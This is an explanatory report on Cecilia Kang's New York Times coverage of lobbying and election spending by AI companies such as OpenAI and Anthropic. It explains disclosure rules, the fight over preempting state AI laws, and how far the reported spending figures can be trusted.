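# Cecilia Kang's reporting on AI industry lobbying and spending in Washington

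## Kang's Washington reporting and the rules on political money

Cecilia Kang is a New York Times correspondent who covers technology and regulatory policy from Washington. Since 2023 the newspaper has reported on how companies that build artificial intelligence, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta, have hired lobbyists and courted two administrations. It has also covered the money that companies, executives and investors put into elections. Kang wrote or co-wrote at least three of the main stories. They cover both lobbying, which is paid contact with officials about laws and policies, and election spending, which is meant to influence who holds office. American law treats the two separately and sets different disclosure rules for each, and much of what a reporter can prove depends on those rules.

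### Career and beat

Kang covered regulators long before she covered AI. Worth's *Cecilia Kang*, a short profile from Kang's years at The Washington Post, traces her start to AP-Dow Jones in New York and Seoul, where she was bureau chief during the 1998 Asian economic crisis. She then wrote for the San Jose Mercury News. At the Post she covered the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone, broadcast and internet networks, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection. She moved to the Times in 2015, after ten years at the Post. An Aspen Institute biography lists her subjects as privacy, cybersecurity, antitrust and the digital divide (unequal access to the internet).

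Kang became known to a wider public through her reporting on Facebook. She belonged to the Times team that won the George Polk and Gerald Loeb awards for its coverage of the company and was a Pulitzer finalist. She then wrote *An Ugly Truth* with Sheera Frenkel, a Times colleague who covers cybersecurity. Harper published the American edition, and Hachette's page for the book lists the British edition as on sale from July 13, 2021. According to the Publishers Weekly review, the book is based on interviews with current and former employees, investors, regulators and lawmakers, and covers the exploitation of users' data, the Russian hackers who used the platform and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Kang had therefore written at length about a technology company that Washington was slow to regulate before she covered the AI companies.

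More recent biographies put AI first. *Cecilia Kang*, from Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy, where she had a discussion group, describes her focus as the global race to dominate AI and the technology giants' lobbying campaign against regulation. This implies that the companies lobby to avoid rules, but the record from 2023 complicates that view. The Georgetown page and Aspen Digital's *Cecilia Kang* both credit her with reporting that led to regulatory investigations into Apple, Google and Amazon, but neither names the articles. The two pages share most of their wording, so they probably reproduce one standard biography and count as one source for the claim.

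### The articles

These are the main Times stories on AI companies and Washington that relate to Kang's coverage, in order of publication. Her byline is certain for three of the seven.

- June 7, 2023: *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*, on the OpenAI chief executive's meetings with lawmakers. Byline unconfirmed.
- February 2025: an article on how Altman won over President Trump, which The Japan Times (2025) reprinted on February 9. Byline unconfirmed.
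- March 2025: *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules*, on the companies' change of course after the Biden years. Byline unconfirmed.
- November 30, 2025: *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, an investigation of the White House adviser David Sacks. By Kang, Tripp Mickle, Ryan Mac, David Yaffe-Bellany and Theodore Schleifer.
- December 28, 2025: *From A.I. to Chips, Big Tech Is Getting What It Wants From Trump*, on the industry's gains in Trump's first year back. By Kang; The San Juan Daily Star reprinted it under Kang's name.
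- February 23, 2026: *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz in Support of A.I. Regulation*, on election advertising by a group that favors AI safeguards. By Kang.
- May 2026: *Silicon Valley's A.I. Lobbying Blitz Reaches a Fever Pitch*, on the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's Washington operations. Byline unconfirmed.

Kang may have written those four articles even though her byline is unconfirmed, since reprints and summaries often drop the author's name. This report credits them to the newspaper until a byline is confirmed. Other Times reporters cover related subjects. For example, *What's with Silicon Valley's split over closing boarders to Chinese AI* (Vogel, 2026) quotes a July 25, 2026 story by Mike Isaac, Kate Conger, Ana Swanson and Meaghan Tobin on whether the United States should restrict Chinese open-source models.

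### What the stories rest on

The Sacks investigation combines more kinds of evidence than any other story on the list. Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. Such employees are temporary or part-time federal officials who may keep outside work under looser ethics rules than full-time officials. The five reporters worked from his public financial disclosures and two ethics waivers, which are written permissions for officials to work on matters that could affect their own finances. They also saw a proposal to potential sponsors of an AI summit.

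These documents are the most reliable part of the story, but they have gaps. Sacks reported his holdings himself, and The New York Times acknowledged that his filings omit the value of the technology stakes he kept and when he sold others. The reporters also had to decide what counts as an AI company, and they went by how companies present themselves to customers. The filings list most of these companies as software or hardware makers, so using the filings' labels would give a far smaller number.

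The article relies on unnamed people for events inside the White House and gives the number of sources for each claim. It cites two for the chief of staff's intervention over who would host the summit and five for the internal discussions of chip sales abroad. In one case it adds that the sources lacked permission to discuss the matter. These counts are useful, but they don't show which side the sources were on. Some officials had opposed Sacks on chips, and people who lose a policy fight have a reason to talk to a newspaper.

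Spokeswomen for Sacks, the White House and Nvidia answered on the record, and the reporters put several of their denials next to the claims. They also noted which companies declined to comment or did not respond. The reporters estimated roughly $21 million in ticket sales for the annual conference of Sacks's podcast by multiplying a $7,500 ticket price by public attendance estimates. That figure is too high if many guests came free or at a discount.

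The 2023 article on Altman, by contrast, names nearly all of its sources, including Senators Richard Blumenthal, Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, Representative Ted Lieu, OpenAI's policy chief Anna Makanju and Microsoft's president Brad Smith. Anyone can check their statements with them. The article's weakness is its choice of sources, most of whom had welcomed Altman or worked with him. Hawley was wary, and the sharpest criticism comes near the end from Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, who pointed out that Altman had a stake in the rules he was proposing.

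The February 2025 article, by contrast, attributes its account of a 25-minute phone call between Altman and Trump to three people familiar with it, as the Japan Times reprint shows. No public filing covers such a call. AI Directory's summary of the May 2026 lobbying story points to public lobbying filings. Readers can look up those filings and compare them with the article if they know what the forms leave out.

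### What a lobbying disclosure contains

A lobbying disclosure is a quarterly report in which a company or lobbying firm tells Congress how much it spent on or earned from federal lobbying, and on which issues. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires the report, which is due 20 days after the quarter ends. Small operations are exempt. Since January 2025, a company with its own lobbyists has had to register only if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside firm only if it earns more than $3,500 from a client.

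On the form, the filer names the client and picks the general issue areas from a fixed list. Under each area, the filer describes the specific issues, with bill numbers where possible, and names the lobbyists who worked on them and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. The filer also reports the money as a single good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The $1.97 million that Quartz (2026) reported for Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2026 is a rounded estimate of this kind.

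Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), published the day after that quarter's deadline, shows what a reporter can typically learn from such a filing. It reports the total spent and the subjects lobbied on, including cybersecurity, AI safety standards and export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, here advanced AI chips to China. It also reports that the company's lobbyists had meetings in both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department. The law does not require companies to divide the total by issue, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the money went to chips and how much to safety standards.

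The law also doesn't require disclosure of which officials the lobbyists met, what they said, or whether they supported or opposed a bill. Two companies can list the same bill number when one wants it passed and the other wants it defeated. The filings also leave out some people who try to influence officials, because someone counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact for a client and spending at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who visits for two days of dinners and briefings will rarely reach that share, so a tour like Altman's in 2023 can barely appear in the filings.

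A company's lobbying total already includes what it paid outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same payments as income, so adding the two counts the money twice. Comparisons between companies are also less exact than they appear, because companies may choose among methods for calculating the total. Two of the methods use definitions from the tax code, and one of those counts lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public, which the lobbying law's own definition leaves out.

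The forms don't break down spending by issue, which matters most for the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic lobby mainly about AI, so their totals are a fair measure of their AI lobbying. Amazon, Google and Meta also lobby on taxes, antitrust and privacy, so their spending on AI lobbying can't be calculated from these forms.

Researchers who want an industry-wide measure therefore tend to count lobbyists. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady searched the filings for AI terms and found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues. Such a count measures breadth, since a lobbyist who raised AI once among ten other subjects counts as much as one who worked on nothing else all year.

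Counts of lobbyists can also mislead. Public Citizen's 2024 report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, counted 3,410 AI lobbyists for 2023, but this is the number of client-lobbyist pairings, so one person working for both Apple and Oracle appears twice. According to its notes, Public Citizen's later report, *Generative Influence*, includes lobbying on data centers, which the 2024 report did not. Part of any increase between the two reports therefore comes from the change in definition.

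### Super PACs and dark money groups

Election money falls under separate rules and is mostly reported to a different agency, the Federal Election Commission. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporations' independent election spending in *Citizens United v. FEC* and an appeals court applied the same reasoning to donations in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. Individuals, companies and unions may give to super PACs, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not.

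A super PAC can raise unlimited sums, but it must name every donor who gives more than $200 in a year, with the date and amount, and list what it spends. It must report spending on advertising for or against a candidate within 48 hours once the total for a race reaches $10,000, and within 24 hours for $1,000 or more in the last weeks before the vote. It reports donors' names only monthly, quarterly or half-yearly, so voters may see an advertisement well before they can learn who paid for it.

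A dark money group is a nonprofit that can spend on politics without publicly naming its donors. Most are "social welfare" organizations or trade associations under sections 501(c)(4) and 501(c)(6) of the tax code, and they are not allowed to make politics their primary activity. Their yearly returns to the Internal Revenue Service show income, spending and large grants, but the public copies omit donors' names. With extensions, the return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027, a year after that year's election. If a group openly urges a vote for or against a candidate, it must report that spending to the election commission and name donors who gave for that purpose, but donors to its general work can stay anonymous.

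A dark money group can also give to a super PAC, which then lists the group as its donor but not the people who funded the group. A super PAC's filing therefore reliably shows who gave it money, but less reliably where that money originally came from. Some donors choose to identify themselves.

Two political operations recur in the coverage of AI. Leading the Future is a super PAC network whose funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action is a political group that received $20 million from Anthropic. The two disagree mainly about which level of government should write the rules for AI.

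### Preemption

Preemption is federal action that overrides or blocks state laws, in this case those on AI. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law.

A federal law can replace state rules with a national standard, weak or strong, or it can forbid the states to regulate without setting a national standard. Leading the Future wants light national rules in place of state laws. Public First Action supports state laws as long as there are no strong federal ones. A company can therefore call for federal regulation and for fewer rules overall at the same time, so a reporter has to ask what the federal rule would contain.

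An attempt to attach preemption of state AI rules to the budget reconciliation bill failed in the summer of 2025. In November, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Sacks and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, were pushing to add preemption to the annual defense bill, targeting emerging rules in New York and California. Scalise soon gave up on that route, conceding that the defense bill was not the best place for it, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

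## Did AI companies reverse their position on regulation?

*Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules*, a March 2025 New York Times article, reported that the industry had changed its mind about regulation. For just over two years, technology executives had made the unusual request that Washington regulate them. They warned that generative AI could disrupt elections and national security and eventually eliminate millions of jobs. After Trump's election they "changed their tune, and in some cases reversed course", and asked the government to stay out of their way. The article listed blocking state AI laws first among their requests.

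The article's main evidence for the earlier position is the testimony that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He said that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" to limit the risks of increasingly powerful models, as DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he wanted companies to test their models before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results. For models above a certain level of capability, he suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements". Licensing requires companies to get the government's permission, while registration may only require them to notify it, so Altman left open whether they would need permission.

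Altman also spoke for only one company. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

### What the companies asked for in 2025

Anyone can check most of the Times's list, because the companies made their requests to the White House in writing. In February 2025, the Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. The government released all the comments in April, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*.

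The Times was right about OpenAI and Google on state laws, though both asked for less than a ban on every state AI rule. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, proposed a "purely voluntary" federal program. Companies that joined would keep the government informed about their models' risks and capabilities. In return, they would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable ones. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had already vetoed. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. According to PYMNTS's summary, Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs.

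The Times's wording fits the filings less well on copyright. The paper reported that the companies wanted the administration to declare it legal to train AI on copyrighted material. According to the newsletter Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta did ask for an executive order classing such training as fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission. Lehane asked more vaguely for the government to resist foreign copyright rules and weigh in on court cases "where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk". Google defended fair use without requesting a declaration. All three wanted the same result, though, and Lehane claimed that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies lacked fair use.

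The filings bear out the rest of the list, unevenly across companies:

- **Federal data.** OpenAI wanted the government to digitize its paper records, and Google wanted it to release datasets useful for commercial training.
- **Energy.** Google asked for faster permits and more transmission lines. OpenAI proposed a "National Transmission Highway Act" and possible exemptions from environmental review.
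- **Money.** OpenAI supported tax credits, loans and government guarantees. The trade group TechNet asked for deductions, accelerated depreciation and grants, as Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported.

The companies also asked for some forms of oversight, which the Times left out of its list. OpenAI wanted the federal program to coordinate technical standards for safeguarding frontier models, and Google wanted the Commerce Department to create tests for major AI risks. Both proposals were voluntary. Google also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. But the companies wrote little about safety in their filings. Platformer found the word once in Google's and not at all in Meta's. It appears a few times in OpenAI's, including in the name of the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body.

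Anthropic's filing doesn't fit the claim that AI companies reversed their position. Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the Safety Institute, build up federal testing and tighten export controls on chips. It wrote that if evidence showed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. It did not ask for preemption or a copyright ruling. It did call for 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. It also framed its safety proposals as national security measures, which suited the new administration.

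### The newspaper's lawsuit

The Times has a stake in the copyright request. In December 2023 it sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they infringed its copyright by using its articles to train AI models. The companies deny this. A federal position that such training is fair use could weaken the newspaper's case and those of other publishers suing OpenAI, including eight papers owned by Alden Global Capital, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

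The article's opening paragraphs mention the copyright request but not the lawsuit. The Times usually discloses the lawsuit further down, next to a passage on OpenAI or copyright, so the article may have disclosed it later. Platformer put a disclosure at the top of its column because the author co-hosts a Times podcast and his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

The lawsuit gives the newspaper a reason to present the copyright request as bolder than it was, and its wording is stronger than OpenAI's and Google's filings support, but there is no evidence that the lawsuit caused this. Platformer also read OpenAI's filing as a push for a firm declaration, though its author has a Times connection too. The lawsuit has no obvious bearing on the companies' other requests, and readers can confirm those requests without relying on the newspaper. Agence France-Presse had reported the same shift days earlier,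 in a story that mentioned the litigation and that ABS-CBN published as *Trump's call for AI deregulation gets strong backing from Big Tech*.

### Three explanations for the change

One explanation is that the companies reversed course once politics allowed it. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, where Altman suggested licenses in 2023 but Lehane proposed a voluntary program in 2025. The technology had become more capable by then, so under Altman's original reasoning the case for binding rules should have grown stronger. The change of president explains the timing better. Google welcomed that change in its filing, writing that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and that this was beginning to shift under the new administration.

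The companies say they always wanted one national standard and that competition with China made it urgent. Altman did make his proposals to the federal government, and in August 2024, before the election, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's author, arguing that Washington should regulate frontier models. By March 2025 state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, by Lehane's count. He argued that such laws bind American companies more easily than Chinese ones, giving China an advantage. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, which he thought showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. In an interview reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), he said that escaping state rules was "part of the incentive" for companies to work with the federal government.

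This account explains why OpenAI dislikes state laws but not why the federal rules became voluntary. Platformer also pointed out that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek became widely known. Anthropic responded to the same Chinese competition by asking for more government testing and stricter chip controls.

A third possibility is that the companies' position changed little. TIME reported in 2024 that AI companies which called for regulation in public often pushed for permissive or voluntary rules in private meetings with congressional offices. If so, Trump's election only made it safe to push for those rules openly. That would explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while Biden was president, and it would mean the 2023 testimony was mostly public relations. But TIME relied largely on unnamed people who knew of the meetings, and lobbying disclosures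 can't confirm their accounts.

The evidence best supports a mixed answer. OpenAI resisted state rules before Trump won the election and publicly retreated from mandatory federal rules afterward. "Reversed course" is therefore fair for OpenAI on licensing. It fits Google and Meta less well, since neither had been so closely identified with licensing, and it doesn't fit Anthropic. The Times qualifies the claim with "in some cases", but not in its headline.

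### The fight over state laws

The companies' positions on preemption can be used to test their explanation. If they want a national standard, they should want Congress to write one when it overrides state laws. A ban on state laws with nothing in their place would be acceptable to a company that mainly wants fewer rules.

In 2025 the House passed a tax bill containing such a ban, which would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without creating a federal standard. The ban was a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Even TechNet had asked only for a moratorium on state frontier-model laws "until national standards are adopted". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban in a Times opinion essay that June. The ban collapsed after Senator Marsha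 Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that by August OpenAI, Meta and Google were still pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, had already proposed withholding federal funds from states with burdensome AI rules. The plan took no position on copyright, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The White House's AI Action Plan*.

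After the attempt to use the defense bill also failed, Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It made a "minimally burdensome" national framework federal policy and gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, according to The National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework* (2025). It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, according to the law firm Wiley's *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The order could start lawsuits and agency proceedings, but it could not by itself cancel a state law. Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote to OpenAI's filing that preemption would require an act of Congress. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push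 to Override State* (2026) says the order's legal theories "may face significant obstacles in court".

Kang's article on the industry's gains under Trump followed on December 28. The blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2025) posted what is probably the same article that day. The post describes a "mutually beneficial alliance" and reports that seven technology companies together announced $1.4 trillion in domestic data center and manufacturing projects in 2025. Trump used the companies' support to advance his economic agenda. This shows that both sides gained, which fits the political explanation, but not that any company traded an investment for a policy.

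On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking it to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety. Existing regulators and industry-led standards would provide oversight, according to Mondaq's *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the administration also wanted the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted material is lawful. So a year after the filings, Meta still lacked the declaration it had requested.

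By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a national standard to replace them. This test counts against the companies' explanation, because Meta and Andreessen Horowitz backed a ban that included no national standard. OpenAI's case is less clear because it began to support some state laws.

### What the companies supported in 2026

OpenAI's new approach was to get states to pass similar laws, which Lehane called "reverse federalism", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*. If enough large states do so, companies get something close to a national standard without Congress. Lehane told Politico in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that the aim was to "de facto create a national standard". OpenAI had already endorsed California's AI safety law and lobbied in New York,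 and Illinois was next.

OpenAI endorses a binding safety law, so "opposing rules" describes its position poorly, but it still prefers weaker rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that in Massachusetts, OpenAI backed a milder frontier safety bill than the version Anthropic had endorsed weeks earlier. OpenAI's version left out Anthropic's requirement for independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and its provision letting the state attorney general sue companies that failed to comply.

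In a March 2025 filing, Google argued that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. But *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which Google published in June, proposed an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI under federal supervision. Developers would publish safety frameworks, undergo annual audits and confirm before each major release that they had followed their own rules. The industry would still have a large role, with representatives on the regulator's board, and the audit reports would stay confidential.

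Federal policy had also changed by then. In May 2026 the White House was considering an order that would require government testing and approval before companies could release models, according to press reports discussed by the advocacy group Encode. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described an administration that opposed regulation but intervened company by company, with few published standards. Companies facing that kind of intervention have good reason to prefer written rules that apply to everyone. This supports the political explanation. Companies moved toward regulation when government intervention became likely, much as they had moved away from it when Trump took office.

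In July, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly lobbying for government model reviews that would also cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Some rivals wanted the government to focus on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because those were the most capable. The story relied on unnamed sources and didn't show how strict a review either company would accept. Even so, companies that only wanted less regulation would have little reason to ask for wider reviews.

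### The objection that rules favor incumbents

AI companies would have a reason to support rules that hurt their competitors more. A review with a fixed cost is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but a serious one for a startup. Amodei has argued that once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards. A rule requiring developers to keep that control would in effect ban open-weight models and benefit the companies that sell access to closed ones.

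Axios reported that critics such as David Sacks call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants, but it's still regulatory*, went further and argued that no capture is needed because big business created the rules. Some large companies also defend open models. In a letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, the reasons given are competition and more control for Americans over the technology they use.

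The companies can point to Altman's statement in 2023, reported in GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*, that oversight should focus on the few developers able to train the most powerful systems, including OpenAI. Such rules would apply mainly to the leading companies. Google's proposal would at first cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and later switch to a test of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Meta and SpaceXAI, the rivals named in The Information's report, are not startups either.

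The strength of this objection therefore depends on what triggers a review. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a trigger based on capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity. If the threshold is high, a small developer faces no review until its model is about as dangerous as the leading companies' models were when they came under review. At that point, the safety argument for review applies equally to the small developer. The objection is much stronger against a low threshold, or against a rule that singles out open-weight models regardless of their capabilities.

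## What the spending on lobbying and elections shows

In May 2026, the Times article *Silicon Valley's A.I. Lobbying Blitz Reaches a Fever Pitch*, whose byline is unconfirmed, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were opening offices in Washington, hiring lobbyists and spending more on lobbying. According to AI Directory's summary, Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000.

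The lobbying disclosures confirm this. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives the same four numbers from the filings, and both companies set records that quarter. Other coverage also confirms OpenAI's office. Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*, reported that the company planned a space called "The Workshop", where policymakers, educators and nonprofits could learn to use its products. Hoodline's *OpenAI turns Penn Quarter office into AI showroom for power brokers* (2026) reports that the Washington team worked from a WeWork before moving to the Gallup Building.

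The fight over regulation explains only part of Anthropic's increase. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and its first-quarter filing lists defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" among its subjects. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline while the two sides negotiated, as Axios reported. Anthropic would have needed more lobbyists to handle these conflicts even if Congress had no AI bills.

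### The quarterly figures

Both companies set spending records again in the second quarter. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, up from the $910,000 that Axios (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier. OpenAI spent $1.2 million, up from $620,000, but its nonprofit arm had reported another $150,000 in a separate 2025 filing. If the 2026 figure covers both arms, OpenAI's spending grew by 56% rather than 94%.

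The table includes Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia for scale. It combines Axios's figures with Nvidia's from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) provides the 2025 totals for every company except Anthropic.

| Company | All of 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
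|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | nearly $3 million | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |

Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry. Its spending has since levelled off, at $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*) compared with $5.8 million a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). The AI developers are catching up, but in the second quarter Meta still spent nearly twice as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

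*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter. That was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The total can't simply be added to the table as the next quarter, because the 23% rise implies second-quarter spending of about $6.1 million, while the companies' own filings for that quarter add up to only $4.42 million.

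POGO may have added the income that outside lobbying firms reported, which would count some payments twice, or it may have included more corporate entities. Its growth rates are still useful if it used the same method each quarter. If the spending in the companies' own filings also grew 23%, it would have been about $5.4 million in the third quarter.

### Two claims about the May article

According to its quarterly filings, Anthropic spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier, and 2.2 times as much in the second quarter. These figures don't support the claim, made in some summaries of the May article, that its lobbying rose tenfold in a year.

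Anthropic's lobbying spending did grow tenfold or more if the comparison starts in 2023. The company spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and about 15 times as much in 2025. But it was only starting to lobby in 2023 (Issue One dates its first lobbying to March 2024), and almost any later budget looks large next to a first year's.

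The summaries also give $47.8 million as the combined spending of Meta, Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The 2025 totals in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* add up to $44.3 million, including $13.1 million for Alphabet. The gap may come from how Alphabet is counted, since more than one of its units lobbies. For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One counted $5.3 million for Alphabet, while Axios counted $3.57 million for Google. Differences of that size over four quarters would more than cover the $3.5 million gap. The $44.3 million figure is safer until someone publishes the calculation behind the $47.8 million.

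### Why totals for 2025 differ

Estimates for the whole industry vary even more, because they measure different things. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put AI-related lobbying in 2025 at almost $130 million. Axios's total of more than $105 million covers all federal lobbying by 11 technology companies, not only lobbying on AI.

Bloomberg Government added up the income that outside lobbying firms reported from their clients on any filing that mentioned AI or a related term. It left out the reports that companies file for themselves, so its figures can differ from companies' own disclosures. For example, it found that Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025. The firm's own disclosures, as Axios reported them, total $1.44 million for the first half of that year alone, and they cover its own staff and subjects such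 as digital assets and money laundering.

The same method can also overstate AI lobbying. If a client pays a firm to lobby on taxes, trade and AI, the whole payment counts as AI lobbying. The search terms included "robotics", "GPU" and "smart glasses", and the clients come from every industry. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America, which lobbies to protect its members' copyrights from AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

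The $130 million figure includes more than the AI industry's spending, and the $105 million figure includes more than technology companies' spending on AI. Adding them together would be even less accurate because it could count some money twice, since payments from a company like Meta to outside firms can appear in both.

Even two figures from the same organization may not be comparable. Bloomberg Government called the $37.2 million that firms earned in the fourth quarter of 2025 a record. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, then used Bloomberg Government's analysis to report more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That would put the first quarter of 2025 at about $39 million, which is higher than the record, so the method must have changed.

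None of these totals includes fees for advice from people who aren't registered to lobby for the client. TurbineOne, a defense AI company, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on messaging, but Forbes Tate isn't registered as its lobbyist and doesn't disclose the fees.

### What Public Citizen counted

Tanglis and O'Grady avoided the money problem by counting lobbyists. They found 3,570 whose House filings in 2025 mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, counted 13,699 federal lobbyists that year, so the share was 26%, up from 11% in 2022.

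A lobbyist counts toward the share after one matching filing in a year, so the share doesn't measure time or money spent on AI. Filers also list lobbyists under a general issue area, so a lobbyist can count even if only a colleague handled the AI bill in that area.

The search also misses people. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a company lobbying for data centers might write only "energy infrastructure", which their search terms would not catch.

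The number of organizations that reported lobbying on AI rose from 304 in 2022 to 1,024 in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of lobbyist-client pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest.

### Kang's February 2026 article

Election spending is much larger than lobbying spending. Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action was $20 million, more than six times what the company spent on lobbying in all of 2025.

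On February 23, 2026, Kang reported on how Public First Action was using its money. The opening of her article, which Telecomlive reposted as *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC begins an ad blitz*, describes an advertisement in northern New Jersey that urged residents to tell their representative, Josh Gottheimer, to vote against a bill that would stop states from protecting people against AI scams. Gottheimer is the Democratic co-chair of a House commission on AI, so his position could affect more than one vote. Kang also reported that the group had raised nearly $50 million and hoped to reach $75 million.

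Later reporting fits those numbers. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead the group, said in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* that it had more than $50 million on hand. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that the group had raised $80 million by the end of June.

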